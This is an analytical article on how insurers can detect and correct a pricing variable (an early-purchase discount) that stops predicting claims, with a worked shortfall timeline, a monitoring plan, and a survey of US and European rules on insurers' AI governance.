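Suppose the advice immediately raises early buyers' share of sales to 20%. The price is based on a claim frequency that is 1.2 percentage points too low for them, so at £3,000 a claim, the average early-buyer policy costs the insurer £36 more than expected. Each month of sales at the old price therefore adds £60,000 to the eventual shortfall. The insurer tracks policies sold since the advice and, allowing for late reports, has enough claims for an alarm after nearly seven months. Diagnosis and internal approval take a month each.

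| Month | Step | Early-buyer policies in force at the wrong price | Shortfall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The advice spreads | 0 | £0 |
| 7 | Claims set off an alarm | 11,700 | £122,500 |
| 8 | Analysts finish the diagnosis | 13,300 | £160,000 |
| 9 | The new price starts | 15,000 | £202,500 |
| 12 | The first affected policies renew | 15,000 | £337,500 |
| 21 | The last affected policies renew | 0 | £540,000 |

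When the new price starts, more than 60% of the shortfall is still to come, because it will arise from policies the insurer has already sold. The correction would therefore probably look like a failure if judged by the next quarter's loss ratio. The insurer would be unwise to add the £540,000 to future prices, because new customers would be paying for other people's claims and could choose a cheaper rival.

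Detection is the easiest part of this timeline to shorten. If edited quotes had triggered the alarm after one month, the new price could have started in month 3 and the shortfall would have been £180,000. Waiting for the normal annual cycle could delay the correction until two years after the advice spread, by which time the shortfall would have reached £1.44 million.

British insurers don't need a regulator's approval for a new price, but many American ones have to file it and sometimes wait for permission. A two-month wait would raise the shortfall to £660,000. In Connecticut, a rate change for personal policies such as motor and home can take effect as soon as the insurer files it, according to ResourcePro's *Connecticut Extends Flex-Rate Insurance Filing Provisions Through 2030*. To qualify, the statewide average must move by no more than 6%, and no territory can rise by more than 15%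 within 12 months.

The early-buyer correction would fit within those limits. Early buyers account for about 16% of premiums, so raising their price by 20% would add 3.2% to total premiums. A territory would exceed the 15% limit only if early buyers paid more than three quarters of its premiums. A bigger change, such as a new rating plan, may not qualify.

A full refit might also lead to a longer review. According to the NAIC's *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?*, states can refer property and casualty pricing models to the NAIC's model review team, which requires comprehensive documentation. The service is free to states, which still make the final decision. An insurer in a hurry might file the single correction first and the full refit later.

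### A monitoring plan that a reviewer can check

Much of the delay after an alarm comes from people working out who should do what. An insurer can settle that in advance, with an entry like this for each variable on its watch list:

| Item | Entry for the purchase date |
|---|---|
| Reason for using it | Organised people buy early and drive carefully |
| Event that would break the link | Customers learn that buying early is cheaper |
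| Segments | Early buyers from comparison sites, and early buyers from other channels |
| Weekly check | Share of customers who move their start date later between quotes, normally 2%; alarm above 5% |
| Monthly checks | Early buyers' share of sales, normally 8%, with an alarm above 10%; cumulative-sum chart of claims, with an alarm above 3 |
| Yearly checks | Test on a later year, and a refit without the variable |
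| Extra check | Within a week of new advice on comparison sites or a change to the quote software |
| Owner | One named pricing actuary, with a named deputy |
| Authority | The owner can suspend the discount, or the whole model, for new quotes the same day; a committee reviews the decision within two weeks |

The alarm levels are judgements, but a reviewer can check how likely they are to be reached by chance. In a month with 8,300 sales, a 10% share of early buyers is nearly seven standard deviations above normal, so chance is very unlikely to set off that alarm. Seasonal habits might, for instance if people buy earlier before the summer holidays, so the analyst should compare the figure with the same month last year.

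Authority to suspend a model is of little use without a replacement. The fallback could be the previous version of the model, or the current one with a smaller discount. Where insurers may charge only the rates they have filed, they would have to file the fallback in advance. Otherwise the model owner's only quick option might be to stop selling policies, which regulators may also restrict.

A reviewer should ask for the log of past alarms as well as the plan. According to the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators in August that monitoring should lead to action. When a model drifts, he would look for a changed threshold, a limit on the model's use or added human review. He said a dashboard is weak evidence if it never leads to a change. He also recommended deciding in advance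 which changes should trigger a new review.

If an insurer runs 30 charts and each raises a false alarm about once a decade, it should expect around nine false alarms in three years. An empty log over that period would suggest that nobody was running the charts, or that somebody had set the thresholds too high to be useful. The reviewer can test the system by increasing one segment's claims by 20% in a copy of old data, then timing how long the alarm takes to reach its owner.

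### What American regulators require

As of December 2026, American rules on insurers' use of AI mostly require documentation. The NAIC adopted its model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and states apply it by issuing their own versions. Alaska, Arkansas and Connecticut did so in 2024 (NAIC, 2026). Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme of controls for their AI systems and be ready to show examiners how they manage and test those systems. The NAIC encourages testing for errors and unfair discrimination but doesn't set a method, threshold or frequency. An insurer could probably meet these expectations without checking whether early buyers' claims match their price.

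The NAIC has also drafted a questionnaire for examiners, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which 12 states tested in 2026. It was previously called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) describes the new name as an attempt to reduce confusion, since the document is neither a certification nor a law. Regulators choose which parts to use. They planned to consider a final version for adoption in November.

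In the draft from late August, two of the 15 questions about each high-risk model concern testing. The insurer must discuss how it tested the model for problems such as drift, inaccuracy and unfair discrimination, and how it monitors the model in use. It must also give the date of the last test. An examiner could follow up by asking for the results, but the draft sets no standard for judging them. The draft's definition of model drift includes both virtual and concept drift, so an insurer that monitored only its mix of customers might have a plausible answer.

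In another part of the draft, insurers would describe how their models use each of 24 types of data, including weather, job history and voice analysis. The purchase date isn't on the list, so a regulator would have to suspect it already and add it under "other".

The Connecticut Insurance Department's bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), largely adopts the NAIC's text but adds an annual certification, as the law firm Day Pitney (2024) points out. An officer signs the department's form, and the insurer must keep the supporting records. This is useful because it makes one person answerable for the statements, but the certificate only describes the insurer's controls.

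Connecticut may now go further. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 4 December 2026) reports a proposal that would require both ongoing testing and mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions. How much the testing would help find proxies depends largely on what counts as testing. Comparing predictions with later claims could expose a failed variable, but checking that the software applies the model correctly could not. The halting mechanisms might not stop a pricing model that works as designed but uses an outdated relativity.

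Other states are at earlier stages or have narrower aims. California's insurance department is asking insurers how they use AI and plans a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Colorado's draft test for life insurers checks for racial gaps, not for errors in predicted claims.

Ordinary rate laws may come closest to an outcome test for motor and home insurance. States generally forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and insurers support their filings with claims data. But insurers provide that evidence when they want to change a price, so if one leaves a failing discount alone, regulators may have no new filing to question.

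### What European supervisors require

In August 2025, EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, published an opinion on AI governance for national supervisors. In it, EIOPA explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that are neither banned nor high-risk under the EU's AI Act, including those used for motor and home pricing. EIOPA expects insurers to document their data and models, monitor results and keep systems accurate throughout their use, with stricter controls where the risk is greater. Imsirovic told the NAIC that EIOPA's approach is risk-based and proportionate. The opinion comes closer to outcome testing than the NAIC bulletin does, but it doesn't prescribe a test, and national supervisors decide how firmly to apply it.

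The AI Act itself is stricter about life and health insurance, where it classifies AI systems that assess risk or set prices for individual customers as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Developers, including insurers that build their own models, will then have to test a system against measures and thresholds they set in advance, and collect data on its performance once it is in use.

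These rules require substantive testing and a good deal of paperwork. But the developer still chooses the measures, and a life insurer would probably have to use random holdouts and audits instead of data on deaths. The Act's high-risk duties will not apply to a motor insurer's early-buyer discount.

### Insurers' objections

American insurers have resisted the NAIC's questionnaire from the start. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups had heavily criticized the pilot, saying it was one-sided, had no set duration and could expose participants to penalties. Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle (2025), writing for the life insurers' trade body in *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, asked for a "targeted, streamlined, outcome-focused framework" that would protect confidential information. APCIA, which represents property and casualty insurers,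 told the working group that the industry was united against a model law on AI, according to the NAIC (2025).

NAMIC objected more broadly, arguing that "unfounded notions" about AI were driving new policy on risk-based pricing (Hilton 2025, *NAMIC*). Consumer advocates, by contrast, describe the NAIC's effort as "devoid of any guidance" and the regulators as too close to the industry (Hilton 2025, *Switching Sides*).

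The complaint about paperwork has some merit. One checklist in the August draft has 16 items on policies and procedures, and a small insurer could spend weeks on it without comparing any predictions with claims. Regulators have made some concessions, such as letting insurers reuse answers they gave another state and limiting questions to the subject of an examination.

If regulators focused on outcomes, as life insurers have asked, the questionnaire could be shorter. A regulator could ask for last year's A/E in each segment on the watch list, the date of every alarm and what the insurer did about it. The answers would take a few pages, and an insurer with a working monitoring plan would already have the information. Insurers might not like this questionnaire, though, because the answers would reveal much more about their pricing than a governance policy does. That would probably make the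 argument over confidentiality harder to resolve.
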